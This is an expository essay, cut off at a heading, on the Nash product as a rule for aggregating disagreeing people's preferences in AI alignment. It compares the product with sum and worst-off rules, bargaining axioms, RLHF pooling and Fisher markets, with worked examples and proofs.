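# The Nash product as a rule for combining conflicting preferences in AI alignment, and where its fairness guarantees fail

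## One model for people who disagree

The Nash product is a rule for choosing one option on behalf of people who want different things. Each person has a number for how good each option is for them, and the rule multiplies the numbers for each option and selects the option with the largest product. The rule goes back to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, and economists also call the product Nash social welfare. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, have proposed using it to decide how a single model should behave when the people it affects disagree. The obvious alternatives are to add the numbers (the sum rule) or to look only at whoever comes off worst (the worst-off rule).

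The case for the Nash product rests mainly on two arguments. People who cannot compare their scales of satisfaction could still agree on it if they accept a few axioms about bargaining, and it gives groups influence in proportion to their size. Both arguments depend on conditions that may not hold for a language model, and much of the dispute is about what happens when those conditions fail. Developers cannot avoid the dispute by relying on the data, because the usual way of training on human feedback already combines people's preferences by a rule.

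### How comparisons become a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the online textbook RLHF Book divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences, usually by asking an annotator to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and fit a reward model to them. This is a second network that assigns each response a single number. Third, they train the language model to produce responses with high numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

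The Bradley–Terry model links the comparisons to the numbers. If responses $y$ and $y'$ have rewards $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, then

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. When the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-reward response, and when they differ by 2, 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions, and this causes trouble for the Nash product.

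Leading developers no longer rely on comparisons alone. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it trains the model towards the values in a written constitution, and that crowd workers still help through "preference selection". A constitution moves the disagreement to the principles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the constitution is itself the product of combining preferences over principles, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between them. Outsiders can seldom check whose choices shaped a model. According to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

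The formula above uses one reward function for all annotators. This is reasonable if they share a standard and differ only through lapses of attention, because pooling their choices averages out the errors. If they want different things, the fit still returns one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this is the ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning a comparison against the other candidates.

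The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any number. At the best fit, the slope of the error with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. That slope is proportional to the difference between $y$'s predicted win rate, averaged over opponents, and its actual win rate, so the two rates are equal. The predicted rate is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)$ is the average of $e^t/(e^t+e^{r(z)})$ over opponents $z$. Because $f$ is the same strictly increasing function for every response, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its actual win rate is higher.

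Developers can use the Borda count without knowing it, and the results can be odd. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the fitted reward favours red although a majority puts blue first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with a majority vote before fitting. This apparent data cleaning amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts the pairwise majorities each option wins. Under that rule, blue wins in the five-person example.

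Pooling also fails to maximise total benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If, for example, 80 users in 100 each lose 1 from seeing the information and the other 20 each gain 20, showing it produces a net gain of 320. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward suppresses it. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh call the result of using a single reward model a "majoritarian compromise". That description fits the grant example but not the colours example, in which the majority's favourite lost.

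### A compromise that pooled data cannot find

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a smaller example that isolates the problem. Half the population values the three possible responses, A, B and C, at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. The last row below is an addition to their example.

| Option | First half | Second half | Sum | Product | Lowest |
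|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C by coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

B looks like the natural compromise, but if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the fitted rewards for all three options are equal. The first half picks A over B about 62% of the time and the second half about 38%, which averages to exactly 50%. The other two pairs also average to 50%, so the pooled data look as they would if everyone were indifferent among all three. A sampling accident or an arbitrary tie-break may then lead to the choice of A or C, which leaves half the population with nothing.

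Zhong and colleagues address this by recording which half each comparison came from, learning two reward functions, and only then combining them. Recording the source is not enough by itself, because every option has the same sum, so the sum rule ranks them equally even with perfect knowledge of both halves. Preferring B to A and C requires a rule that is sensitive to how utility is distributed, such as the product or the worst-off rule.

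Even then, the coin flip ties with B. Both give each half an expected utility of 1/2, so a rule based only on expected utilities cannot distinguish them. This tie does not arise in Zhong and colleagues' analysis of learned rewards, which considers only models that give one fixed response to each prompt. Language models ordinarily sample their responses, so the tie can arise in practice.

### Parties, policies and what they can achieve

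A *party* is a person or group whose preferences count as one input to the rule. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a party's utility for a lottery is the expected value of its utility over those outcomes. A *policy* describes the model's behaviour by assigning a probability to each possible response to each prompt.

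Party $m$'s expected utility under policy $\pi$, averaged over the prompts the model will receive, is $V_m(\pi)$. With $M$ parties, each policy gives a vector $(V_1(\pi),\dots,V_M(\pi))$, and the vectors of all available policies make up the achievable set. If policies may randomise freely, this set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This is because any two policies can be mixed into a third that, on every prompt, uses the first one's probabilities with weight $\lambda$ and the second one's with weight $1-\lambda$. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the mixed policy gives every party $\lambda$ times its utility under the first policy plus $1-\lambda$ times its utility under the second.

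In the A, B, C example the achievable set is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with B at its midpoint.

An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. This is a minimal requirement for a collective choice, and here it rules out no point on the line, not even the policy that always answers A. It would rule something out if the value of B changed slightly. If B were worth only 0.4 to each half, the coin flip would be better for both, so B would fail. If B were worth 0.6, it would be better for both than the coin flip, which would fail instead.

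### From the sum to the worst-off

The three rules belong to one family of welfare functions, which turn a vector of positive utilities $v=(v_1,\dots,v_M)$ into a single score. In the form Zhong and colleagues use,

$$W_\alpha(v)=\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M v_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \alpha\le 1,\ \alpha\neq 0.$$

At $\alpha=1$, $W_\alpha$ is the average utility, which ranks policies exactly as the sum does. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, $v_m^\alpha$ is close to $1+\alpha\log v_m$, so $\log W_\alpha$ approaches the average of the logarithms. $W_\alpha$ therefore approaches the geometric mean $(v_1v_2\cdots v_M)^{1/M}$, which ranks policies exactly as the product does. For negative $\alpha$, factoring the lowest utility $v_{\min}$ out of the bracket leaves the average of the terms $(v_m/v_{\min})^\alpha$ inside. None of these terms exceeds 1 and at least one equals 1, so their average lies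 between $1/M$ and 1, and raised to the power $1/\alpha$ it tends to 1 as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity. $W_\alpha$ therefore approaches $v_{\min}$, which gives the worst-off rule.

The convention for $\alpha$ varies between papers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses the same family with $1-\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$, so 0 gives the sum, 1 the product and infinity the worst-off rule.

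Three policies are enough to make the rules disagree:

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

Y ranks first for every $\alpha$ between −1 and about 0.7, so in this case the result does not depend on using exactly the product.

Because the logarithm is strictly increasing, a policy maximises $v_1v_2\cdots v_M$ exactly when it maximises $\log v_1+\log v_2+\dots+\log v_M$. The sum is easier to compute with. A small gain $\delta$ for party $m$ adds about $\delta/v_m$ to it, so the effect of a gain depends on its size relative to the utility the party already has. Going from Z to Y multiplies party 1's utility by 1.5 and party 2's by 0.75, which raises the product because $1.5\times0.75$ is more than 1. Going on from Y to X multiplies them by 1.5 and 1/3, which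 lowers the product.

The logarithm has no value at zero. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) handles this by keeping every payoff slightly above zero. Others want the collapse at zero: *GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model on the square root of user welfare times the model's own welfare, partly so that neglecting either side brings the whole score to nothing. (Its two sides are a user and a model, which is a different problem from a public that disagrees.)

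Parties need not count equally. With positive weights $w_m$ that add up to 1, the weighted Nash product is $v_1^{w_1}v_2^{w_2}\cdots v_M^{w_M}$, or in logarithms $\sum_m w_m\log v_m$, and the general family becomes $(\sum_m w_m v_m^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$. Zhong and colleagues weight their parties equally and call this a normative choice. When parties are groups, a natural alternative is to weight them by size, because if 70 of 100 people share one utility and the other 30 share another, the product over all 100 people is $v_1^{70}v_2^{30}$.

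Suppose A's supporters in the earlier example are a share $w$ of the population. If they get utility $x$, the others get $1-x$, and the Nash rule maximises $w\log x+(1-w)\log(1-x)$. Setting the slope to zero gives $w/x=(1-w)/(1-x)$, so $x=w$. If they are 70% of the population, they get a utility of 0.7, for instance from a policy that answers A 70% of the time and C otherwise. Under the weighted sum rule, the policy would answer A every time, and the worst-off rule would give both groups 1/2 whatever their sizes.

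### One collective policy, and another idea called Nash

"Pluralistic alignment" covers several aims, most of which do not require combining preferences into one choice. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. Personalisation means that the model behaves differently for each user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of steerable pluralism, while *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an adjacent extension.

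The Nash product addresses a different task, which Zhong and colleagues describe as selecting one collective policy. Personalisation beats any compromise where it is possible and affects nobody else. If each half of the population could have its own model, one would answer A, the other C, and everybody would get 1. But Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person. For example, the advice a model gives a landlord can affect the tenant. Steering also needs limits, and choosing which perspectives a model may adopt is again a single decision for everyone.

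Distributional pluralism can produce the same policy as the Nash product. If people in the example answer with their favourites, a distributionally pluralistic model gives A half the time and C half the time, which is one of the policies the product allows. But if B is worth 0.6 to each half of the group, the product selects B, which the distributional model never gives because B is nobody's favourite.

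The Nash product is also easy to confuse with the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player in a game gains by changing strategy alone. The training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) is named after the equilibrium and does not multiply utilities. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) calls equilibrium "a strategic-stability notion rather than a welfare function", and the two concepts can select different outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which has a product of 1, compared with 9 for mutual cooperation.

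Munos and colleagues learn the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, then look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any rival policy. The method can handle cyclic majorities, which no single reward can represent. In the A, B, C example, every comparison splits evenly, so every policy is an equilibrium and the method gives no reason to choose one over another. If A's supporters grow to 51%, A beats both B and C, and the equilibrium is to always answer A. The Nash product weighted by group size would instead give the two groups utilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

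## The case from agreement between parties whose scales cannot be compared

Adding parties' utilities makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for each party, and ordinary utilities don't guarantee that. If $u$ correctly describes a party's preferences over outcomes and lotteries, so does $au+b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. We can therefore say that a party gains twice as much from one change as from another, but not that it gains more than another party does. The first argument for the Nash product is that parties whose utilities can't be compared could still reach an agreement, and that only the agreement that maximizes the Nash product meets a few reasonable conditions.

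### Nash's conditions and his proof

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences. If they do not agree, they get whatever happens without cooperation. Bargaining theorists now call this outcome the disagreement point. Nash measured both utilities from it, so its coordinates are (0, 0). This fixes the zero of each person's utility scale, but the unit of each scale can still be chosen freely.

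The possible agreements form a set $S$ of points $(u_1,u_2)$. It is convex because the two may agree on a lottery. Nash also assumed that it is closed and bounded and contains a point at which both gain. A solution is a rule that picks one point from every such set, and Nash required four things of it (the last belongs to his set-up and is not one of his numbered assumptions):

1. The rule never picks a point when another available point is better for both people.
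2. If swapping the two people leaves the set unchanged, the rule gives them equal utilities.
3. If the rule picks a point from a large set and some of the other points then become unavailable, it still picks the same point. This is "independence of irrelevant alternatives".
4. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change which agreement the rule picks.

Nash defended the third condition by imagining two people who regard a point as a fair bargain when they can choose from the large set. They should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the other points, which would leave them with the smaller set.

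Among the points where both people gain, choosing the one with the largest product $u_1u_2$ meets all four conditions. A point that is better for both has a larger product. Removing other points leaves the maximum where it was. Rescaling one person's utilities multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same point is chosen. In a symmetric set, if a point $(a,b)$ with $a\neq b$ had the largest product, then $(b,a)$ would also be available, and so would their midpoint, whose product $\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2$ is larger than $ab$. So the maximum has $a=b$.

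No other rule meets them. Take any set $S$ and rescale both people's utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Then no point in the rescaled set has $u_1+u_2>2$. If there were such a point, $(1+a,1+b)$ with $a+b>0$, then by convexity the set would also contain $(1+\varepsilon a,1+\varepsilon b)$ for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The product there is $1+\varepsilon(a+b)+\varepsilon^2ab$, which exceeds 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small, contradicting the choice of (1, 1).

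The rescaled set therefore lies on or below the line $u_1+u_2=2$. Since it is bounded, it fits inside a large square that has one side on that line and treats the two people symmetrically. For the square, conditions 1 and 2 allow only (1, 1). The rescaled set lies inside the square and still contains (1, 1), so by condition 3 the rule picks (1, 1) there too. By condition 4, the result also holds on the original scales. The same argument works for $M$ parties, with the plane $u_1+\dots+u_M=M$ in place of the line.

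Whether real parties would accept the result depends on whether they would accept the conditions. The first is not essential. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with the requirement that each person does better than at the disagreement point, and got the same rule. (Something of the kind is necessary, because a rule that always returns the disagreement point meets the other three.)

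Condition 3 is much more contentious. Suppose two parties can reach any point with $u_1+u_2\le1$ and neither utility negative. The product is largest at (1/2, 1/2). If every agreement giving party 2 more than 1/2 then becomes unavailable, party 2's best prospect halves, but the product is still largest at (1/2, 1/2), which now gives party 2 the most it could get. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses an old objection to this, that the best a bargainer can hope for affects what it will settle for.

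Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different list of axioms also leads to a unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its highest attainable gain. Here that means 2/3 for party 1 and 1/3 for party 2. Like the product, this solution is unaffected by rescaling, so the impossibility of comparing scales is not enough to justify choosing the product. Someone who rejects condition 3 but accepts the rest of Nash's argument can reach a different solution, though perhaps not a very different one. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, found that with a weaker version of the condition the remaining solutions still have a representation like Nash's.

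### When one party's numbers change scale

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which raises the total from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56. Nash treats the two people's scales as arbitrary, so the extra unit in the total has no meaning.

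In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two parties have three options, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point. The right-hand half of the table shows the same example with party 1's numbers multiplied by ten.

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Product | Rescaled | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (10, 0) | **10** | 0 |
| Middle | (0.7, 0.7) | **1.4** | **0.49** | (7, 0.7) | 7.7 | **4.9** |
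| Last | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The sum rule now picks party 1's favourite instead of the middle option, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash product's choice stays the same, because if a party's utility changes from $u$ to $au+b$, its utility at the disagreement point changes in the same way. So $b$ cancels out of the party's gain, and $a$ multiplies every option's product. A party therefore gets no advantage from reporting its preferences on a scale from 0 to 10 when others use 0 to 1.

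The worst-off rule also depends on scale when lotteries are available. Before the rescaling, it selects the middle option. Afterwards, it selects a lottery with about an 86% chance of the last option and the middle option otherwise, because this brings both parties' numbers to about 0.96. Party 1 loses most of what it had because it used larger numbers.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the middle option still has a higher weighted product than every other option and every lottery when the weights are unequal, as long as party 1's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. At a weight of 0.8, the best choice is a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the first option and a 2/3 chance of the middle one.

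The same property is convenient when an engineer picks the units. The game-playing agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022) use Nash's rule to choose contracts, with estimated win rates as utilities, and they would choose the same contracts if those utilities were rescaled.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares the product with the sum, argues that the product does compare parties along the set of Pareto optimal outcomes. Along that set, it weighs one party's percentage loss against another's percentage gain, without first needing a common unit. Nash's conditions justify equal percentages as a fair rate of exchange only for people who accept those conditions.

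Another way to deal with arbitrary units is to rescale each party's scores to a common range and then add them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test this on a grant-maker undecided between two versions of utilitarianism, one counting all sentient animals and the other only humans. Under the two theories, cash transfers to the poor score (10, 10), vegan leafleting (20, 0) and eradicating a disease (15, 9). When each theory's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the totals are 1, 1 and 1.4, so disease eradication wins.

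Then a fourth applicant asks for money to inject rats with random chemicals in search of a migraine drug, which scores (−50, 0). Both theories rank this below disease eradication, but adding it widens the first theory's range from 10 to 70. The totals for the original three become about 1.86, 1 and 1.83, so the money goes to cash transfers. The Nash product makes the same switch if the zero is each theory's lowest available score, because the rat experiment moves that zero too. If the zero stays where it was, the product still picks disease eradication. The stretching method can be fixed in a similar way, by measuring the range over Pareto optimal options only. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rate the two approaches as roughly equal on this point.

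A developer must also decide how finely to divide people into parties. Splitting one party into two identical ones doesn't change the weighted product if the two share the original weight, because $v^{\alpha}v^{\beta}=v^{\alpha+\beta}$. Without this sharing, splitting can change the outcome. In the earlier A, B, C example, A's supporters get a utility equal to their weight, which is 1/2 when the two sides have equal weight. If the developer lists A's supporters as two parties and gives all three parties equal weight, A's supporters get 2/3. Splitting also leaves the weighted sum unchanged when the weights are shared, but it can change the result of a rule that follows the largest party. A party with 40% of the weight outranks two others with 30% each, but not if the developer records it as two parties of 20%.

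### From a single bargain to a ranking of every policy

Nash's theorem picks out one agreement, but developers comparing imperfect policies need a ranking of all of them. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura (not the Nakamura above) gave axioms for such a ranking in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They start from an outcome, called the origin, that is at least as bad as any other for everyone, and judge every option by how far each person rises above it. Their ranking must respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike and vary continuously. The order of two options may depend only on people's utilities for those two and the origin, not on what the options are. These axioms lead to ranking options by the product of everyone's gains over the origin.

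Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, characterised the continuous rankings of outcomes that are possible when each party's utility scale has a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit. Such a ranking must stay the same when all of any one party's utilities are multiplied by a positive constant. They also required weak Pareto, which means that an outcome that is better for everyone ranks higher. If utilities are never negative, the only rankings that meet these conditions are those given by weighted products $v_1^{w_1}\cdots v_M^{w_M}$ with no negative weights. If the ranking must also treat the parties alike, the weights are equal, which gives the Nash product.

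The proof is short when utilities are positive. Let $z_m=\log v_m$. Multiplying party $m$'s utility by a positive constant adds a constant to $z_m$. Since this rescaling doesn't affect the ranking, adding the same vector to both sides of a comparison never changes the order. The set $P$ of vectors that rank at least as high as the zero vector therefore determines the whole ranking.

If $x$ and $y$ belong to $P$, then so does $x+y$, because it ranks at least as high as $y$. If $x$ belongs to $P$, so does $x/2$. Otherwise $x/2$ would rank below zero, and adding $x/2$ to both sides would put $x$ below $x/2$ and so below zero. With continuity, these two facts make $P$ a closed convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. $P$ is not the whole space, since $(-1,\dots,-1)$ is worse than zero for everyone. So $P$ lies within some half-space $\sum_m w_mz_m\ge0$.

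$P$ also fills that half-space, because for every $x$, either $x$ or $-x$ belongs to $P$. If $x$ is strictly inside the half-space, then $-x$ is outside it, so $x$ must be in $P$. One outcome therefore ranks at least as high as another exactly when its $\sum_m w_m\log v_m$ is at least as large. The Pareto principle rules out negative weights.

The result weakens when utilities can be zero or negative. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* also considers the strong Pareto principle, by which an outcome ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Weighted products with positive weights satisfy this principle when all utilities are positive. They fail once a utility can be zero, since (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of 0, and no other continuous ranking with the required invariance satisfies it either. If utilities can have any sign, even the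 weak principle leaves only dictatorship, in which one party's utility settles the whole ranking. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of the dictatorship result.

Making the zero arbitrary as well as the unit brings back a problem that Kenneth Arrow identified in 1951. He proved that, with three or more options, a method for combining individual rankings into a collective one must make somebody a dictator if it handles every possible set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options only by how people rank those two. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that using utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid this problem if each person's zero and unit are both arbitrary. Suppose someone values two options at 5 and 3. Changing the zero and unit can turn these values into 1 and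 0, 1,000 and 2, or any other pair in the same order. So when only two options are compared, the utilities show only which one the person prefers, and Arrow's theorem applies.

(Arrow's condition on pairs also goes by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It concerns what may affect the order of two options, whereas Nash's concerns what happens when options disappear.)

Bargaining avoids Sen's result by letting the disagreement point $d$ enter every comparison, which relaxes Arrow's condition in one respect. The ratio $\frac{u(x)-u(d)}{u(y)-u(d)}$ stays the same under any change of zero and unit. The argument from agreement therefore needs less information than the sum rule, but it still needs an outcome that everyone can recognise as the starting point. Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model don't include such an outcome, so someone has to supply it.

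### Compromises that votes and averages miss

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, considers what an AI system should aim for when the people it affects disagree about ethics. One existing answer is a moral parliament. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated version, in which an AI system simulates stakeholders with different values who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follows the outcome. Another answer is to maximise socially expected choiceworthiness, which averages how strongly the different moral views favour an option. Lloyd argues that both can miss attractive compromises, and proposes a target based on bargaining instead.

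The three options in the table show how this can happen. Suppose 60% of people hold the first party's view and 40% the second's. A majority vote picks the first option, however good the middle one is. On the original scales, the weighted average picks the middle option, which scores 0.7 against 0.6 for the first. After the tenfold rescaling, it picks the first, which scores 6 against 4.48 for the middle. The weighted product picks the middle option on both scales. Averaging can therefore find the compromise, but only if someone has set the scales suitably, so the complaint about averaging is narrower than the complaint about voting.

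Some experimental evidence supports the complaint about voting. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) trained agents on a version of the trolley problem, using a utilitarian theory that counts all harms and a deontological one that counts only harms the agent causes. The agents could push someone, do nothing, or switch the track as a compromise. Under Nash voting (named after the equilibrium, and unrelated to the product), the agents followed only the theory with more credence and essentially never chose the compromise. They did compromise when trained with an unknown adversary, as did agents using variance voting, which adjusts each theory's scale by the spread of its values before adding them. Bargaining is evidently not the only way to find a middle option, and a parliament whose delegates negotiate before voting might find it too.

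*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a case where dividing control fails badly. Jane is about to give away her savings and is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If she gives half the money to each theory's preferred programme, the two cancel out. Under both theories, malaria nets are better than doing nothing, though not the best option, while each theory's favourite is worse than doing nothing under the other. If representatives of the two theories could make a deal, they would choose the nets.

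Kaczmarek and colleagues also defend the assumption that scales cannot be compared. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but rival moral theories may share no common measure, so the way people handle ordinary risk need not carry over to moral disagreement. By contrast, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they add that the matter is not clear-cut.

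### Agreement as a target for AI systems

Contractualist moral views base principles on what people could agree to, so their supporters see the Nash product's origin in bargaining as a moral argument for it. *Intuitions of Compromise* calls the product a contractualist account of how to combine values, even though no negotiation takes place. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build a proposal for AI systems on the same idea in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join freely because each expects to do better than with its best outside option. They value such agreement because it prevents one party from imposing its view on the rest.

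Ideally, an AI system would choose the arrangement $x$ with the largest product $\prod_i\Delta u_i(x)$, where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is party $i$'s gain over a baseline without cooperation. Working this out for every decision would be too demanding, so Levine and colleagues want the system to choose among less demanding approximations. When a problem is new and important, it could consult real people, for instance through a citizens' assembly. It could also simulate the negotiation. For routine cases, it could apply a rule that stands in for earlier agreements.

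The simulated version is looser than the formula because the model has to judge for itself how the negotiation would go. In Levine and colleagues' prompt, the model lists everyone involved and the possible actions, then imagines the parties, including those absent from the story, negotiating rationally for mutual benefit. Evidence that such a prompt works well would support simulated agreement in general more than multiplying utilities.

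Contractualism does not require the Nash product either. Levine and colleagues mention other possible standards, including principles that nobody could reasonably reject and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule that each party should get the same fraction of its largest possible gain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) departs further from Nash, proposing that people who disagree should settle on standards for AI systems instead of aggregating their preferences with a formula.

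The formal proposal also gives back part of what the product was meant to secure. Levine and colleagues have the system choose the method $m$ with the highest expected value of

$$\prod_i\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method arrives at and $C$ is the cost of using it. Suppose a stored rule leads to a product of 0.40 at a cost of 0.01, and a simulated negotiation leads to 0.49 at a cost of 0.20. The rule wins, by 0.39 to 0.29. If one party's utilities are now ten times as large, the products become 4.0 and 4.9 while the costs stay the same, and the negotiation wins by 4.70 to 3.99. An arbitrary choice of unit has decided how carefully the system thinks. Subtracting the cost from the logarithm of the product would avoid this, because rescaling a party would then add the same constant to every method's score.

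## The case from influence in proportion to numbers

The second argument for the Nash product, which doesn't depend on bargaining, starts from the idea that everyone a model affects should have equal influence over it, and that people who want the same thing should be able to pool their influence. A tenth of the population should then get at least a tenth of the utility it would have if it controlled the model alone.

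Suppose 100 people form groups of 60, 30 and 10. Each group values its own favourite answer (A, B or C) at 1 and the other two at 0. If the model gives these answers with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the sum rule maximises $60a+30b+10c$, so the model always answers A. The worst-off rule makes the three probabilities equal. The product $a^{60}b^{30}c^{10}$ is largest when $60/a=30/b=10/c$, by the same reasoning as for two groups.

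| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Product | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Worst-off | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

This example is too simple to prove much, since letting each person pick the answer in turn would also give 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A proportional share is harder to define when some answers appeal to several groups at once. Economists have defined it for such cases using markets in which everyone starts with the same amount of money.

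### Prices for goods that buyers divide

In a Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods. Buyer $i$ has a budget $B_i$ and no other use for the money. It values good $j$ at $v_{ij}$ per unit, and if it receives amounts $x_{ij}$, its utility is $u_i=\sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}$. There is one unit of each good. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that a single optimisation problem describes what such a market does:

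$$\text{maximise }\sum_i B_i\log u_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_{ij}\le 1\text{ for each good } j,\quad x_{ij}\ge 0.$$

The objective is the logarithm of the Nash product, with budgets as weights. *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) gives a short proof that the solution is a market equilibrium, assuming that every buyer wants at least one good and each good is wanted by at least one buyer.

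The proof uses the multiplier $p_j$ on the supply of good $j$, which is the rate at which the best achievable objective would rise if there were slightly more of that good. Giving buyer $i$ a little more of good $j$ raises the objective by $B_iv_{ij}/u_i$ per unit. At the optimum this can't exceed $p_j$, and it must equal $p_j$ if the buyer receives any of the good. So

$$\frac{v_{ij}}{p_j}\le\frac{u_i}{B_i},\quad\text{with equality if } x_{ij}>0.$$

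We can treat $p_j$ as a price. The left side is then the utility buyer $i$ gets per unit of money spent on good $j$. No good gives more than $u_i/B_i$, so no bundle that costs $B_i$ can give the buyer more than $u_i$, which it already has. The goods it receives all give exactly $u_i/B_i$, so $p_jx_{ij}=B_iv_{ij}x_{ij}/u_i$. Summing over goods shows that the buyer spends exactly $B_i$. Every price is positive because somebody wants each good, so nothing is left over. Each buyer therefore has the best bundle it can afford and everything sells, which is the definition of a competitive equilibrium. The steps also work in reverse, so every equilibrium maximises the product.

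*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) gives an example with two cakes. Ann likes peanut butter cake and chocolate cake equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Suppose each cake is worth 1/2 to Ann and the chocolate cake is worth 1 to Bob. If Bob gets a share $t$ of the chocolate cake and Ann gets everything else, the Nash product is $t(1-t/2)$, which is largest at $t=1$. So Ann gets the peanut butter cake and Bob gets the chocolate one. A market where each person has a budget of 1/2 gives the same result, with each cake costing 1/2. Neither person would rather have the other's cake. This is true of every such market with equal budgets, because each buyer could have bought what the other bought.

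The equivalence covers some non-linear utilities too, provided that doubling what a buyer receives doubles its utility.

### One policy that everyone shares

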